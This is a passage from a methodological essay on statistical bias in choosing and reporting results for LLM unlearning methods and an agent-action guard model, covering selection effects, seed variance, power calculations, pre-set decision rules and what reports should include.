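Choosing a run on two measures makes it look better on both than it really is. If a developer picks the run with the highest value of MMLU minus WMDP, and both scores have errors of that size, the chosen model will look 1.32 points too capable and 1.32 points too safe on average. The bias is smaller when the runs are tested on the same questions.

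Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, compared ten unlearning methods on a model that handles both images and text. They trained 150 configurations, between 3 and 27 per method. For each method, they kept the configuration with the best average of forgetting and usefulness, then reported its results on the same data they had used to choose it. They warn that the scores are "selection-conditioned and may be optimistic" and that small differences are only descriptive.

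The top two methods tied at 0.647, and the third scored 0.640. Suppose all the configurations were equally good and the average used for selection had a random error of 0.01. Picking the best configuration would then raise that average by about 0.020 for a method with 27 configurations and 0.008 for one with 3. The average makes up two thirds of the final score, so the method with more configurations would gain an advantage of about 0.008 from luck alone, slightly more than the gap between first and third place. The rest of the score measures robustness to attacks, which Chen, He and colleagues deliberately left out of the selection.

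Contests have the same problem. Ramakrishna and colleagues let each SemEval team submit up to five versions and ranked only the best, so teams that submitted more versions had more chances to be lucky. The NeurIPS organisers rescored the entries on a new split of the photographs before awarding prizes.

Selection can also make a model look riskier than it is. In the NeurIPS evaluation, the organisers chose attacks and measured their success on the same models. The chosen attacks worked slightly less well on other models, though the ranking stayed the same. A worst-case score over many attacks can be too pessimistic for the same reason, but overestimating risk is usually safer than underestimating it.

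### A threshold chosen on separate data

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) checked whether choosing a threshold on the test data had inflated its results. Its guard model reviews each action that an AI agent proposes, then allows it, asks the user or refuses. The threshold decides between allowing and asking. The main results use the threshold with the lowest sum of two error rates on the test data: asking when the action was fine, and failing to ask when the user should have decided.

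They then set aside part of the training data and repeated the procedure. They stated the same criterion beforehand, chose the threshold on the reserved data, and ran the tests once.

| Data used to choose the threshold | Threshold | Accuracy, % | Needless questions, % | Missed questions, % | Accuracy on an unfamiliar service, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 0.68 | 91.02 | 5.05 | 4.96 | 85.35 |
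| Reserved data | 0.65 | 91.09 | 4.63 | 5.12 | 84.85 |

Accuracy hardly changed. The unfamiliar service, an email system, had only 198 actions, so the half-point difference there comes from a single action. Selecting the threshold probably had little effect because nearby thresholds treat almost every action alike, so picking the best one gains little from chance.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. At the threshold of 0.65, the two error rates add up to 9.75%. In the original test, no threshold gave a sum below 10.01%. The two sets of results must therefore come from separately trained models, and the difference in training could hide a small selection effect.

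Chen, Hu and Wang also found the best threshold for individual services, which ranged from 0.38 for a ticketing system to 0.78 for a password manager. These values are more likely to reflect chance, because only 688 test actions were split among eight services.

### Differences between training runs

Two runs with the same settings can give different results because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. To compare methods fairly, an analyst should run each with several seeds and report the average and the spread.

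The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the final score has a standard deviation of 0.02 between seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.005, each method needs

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.02 / 0.005)² = 251 runs

Detecting a gap of 0.05 would take about three runs per method. Hardly anyone would do 251 runs to separate two methods close enough to need that many, so it makes more sense to call them tied and choose on other grounds.

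In the NeurIPS analysis, forgetting quality varied more between runs than accuracy did. A single run may therefore give a good estimate of retained capability but a poor estimate of remaining risk.

Users of a released model get one model, not the average of several, so a developer can reasonably train with ten seeds and release the best result. The developer should then test that model again on new questions before quoting its scores.

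### Fixing the rule in advance

An analyst who has already seen the SemEval scores can make either leading team win by setting the MMLU weight to 0.33 or 0.36. Setting the measures, weights and limits before seeing the scores prevents this. Ramakrishna and colleagues set their MMLU floor in advance, so nobody could reasonably accuse them of choosing it to exclude SHA256.

The plan should also state how many runs each method will get, how small a difference counts as a tie, and what happens if no option meets the limits. Contest organisers may have reason to keep some details private. For example, Triantafillou and colleagues did not reveal their attacks during the competition, so that teams would not design methods around them.

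A rule fixed in advance can still be wrong. If an analyst planned to measure capability only with MMLU and then finds that the leading model writes gibberish, they should add a fluency test, explain why, and report which model wins under each rule.

### When another measurement is worth its cost

Another test can improve the choice of operating point only if some plausible result would change that choice. The test's value is the probability that it changes the choice, multiplied by the average gain when it does.

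Suppose a developer prefers model P to model Q but thinks there is a 10% chance that P's hazardous knowledge would return after further training. In that case, releasing P would be worse than releasing Q by 50 units of harm. A test with no false alarms would be worth 0.10 × 50 = 5 units if it always detected the problem, and 3 units if it detected it 60% of the time. If the developer would release P whatever the result, the test would be worth nothing for this decision.

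More precision is often useless by this standard. SHA256's model scored 0.275 on MMLU, with a standard error of about 0.004, which put it roughly 25 standard errors below the official floor. More MMLU questions would not have changed the outcome, but asking all the models a few dozen questions that required written answers might have.

The time and compute needed for evaluation vary widely. Yang and colleagues report that one unlearning run on a small Llama model took between 10 and 20 minutes, a full set of tests under 3 minutes, and a single measure about 3 seconds, so testing existing models more thoroughly takes less time than training another one. The NeurIPS evaluation, by contrast, requires hundreds or thousands of trained models. Replacing the version that used the least compute was worthwhile because it gave a misleading result for Fanchuan, but training 20 times as many models after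 that did not change the ranking. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if checking an unlearned model takes more compute than retraining it from scratch, the developer might as well retrain, unless one evaluation can serve for many later uses of the method.

### What to report

Readers who weigh safety and capability differently need the separate scores, along with reference models for interpreting them. The table gives some results from Chen, He and colleagues, with the harmonic means recalculated from the three components.

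| Model | Forgetting | Usefulness | Robustness | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 | 0.583 |
| Never saw the forget set | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 | 0.603 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 | 0.612 |
| GD | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 | 0.589 |
| GA | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 | 0.171 |

MIP-Editor's forgetting score of 0.717 is only slightly higher than the untreated model's 0.687, which readers couldn't tell if the untreated model were left out. The untreated model scores that high partly because it could complete only 14% of the fill-in-the-blank questions about the forget set. Its average of 0.622 also beats three of the ten methods. GA destroyed most of the model's usefulness but still averaged 0.574, partly because it had the highest robustness score, since a model that can hardly answer anything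 gives attackers little to recover.

Readers can also use the separate scores to try another formula. MIP-Editor and GD tie on the plain average, but under the harmonic mean MIP-Editor ranks first of the ten methods and GD ranks fifth.

A report that lets readers apply their own values should contain:

- every run, including failures, with its settings, seed and score on each measure, and if possible the answers to individual questions for use in non-inferiority tests.
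- an untreated model and a destroyed one, scored with the same tests and formula. For a classifier, the equivalents are a system that blocks nothing and one that blocks everything.
- the largest loss in any subject or user group and the highest remaining risk under any attack, alongside the averages. The report should say how many attacks the testers tried and how much effort they spent.
- the decision rule, with a reason for every weight, limit and tolerance, the date on which the developer fixed them, and the values at which the choice would change.
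- the rejected options and the reason for rejecting each one, especially those that narrowly missed a limit. A reader who would have set that limit slightly lower can then see what they would have chosen instead.
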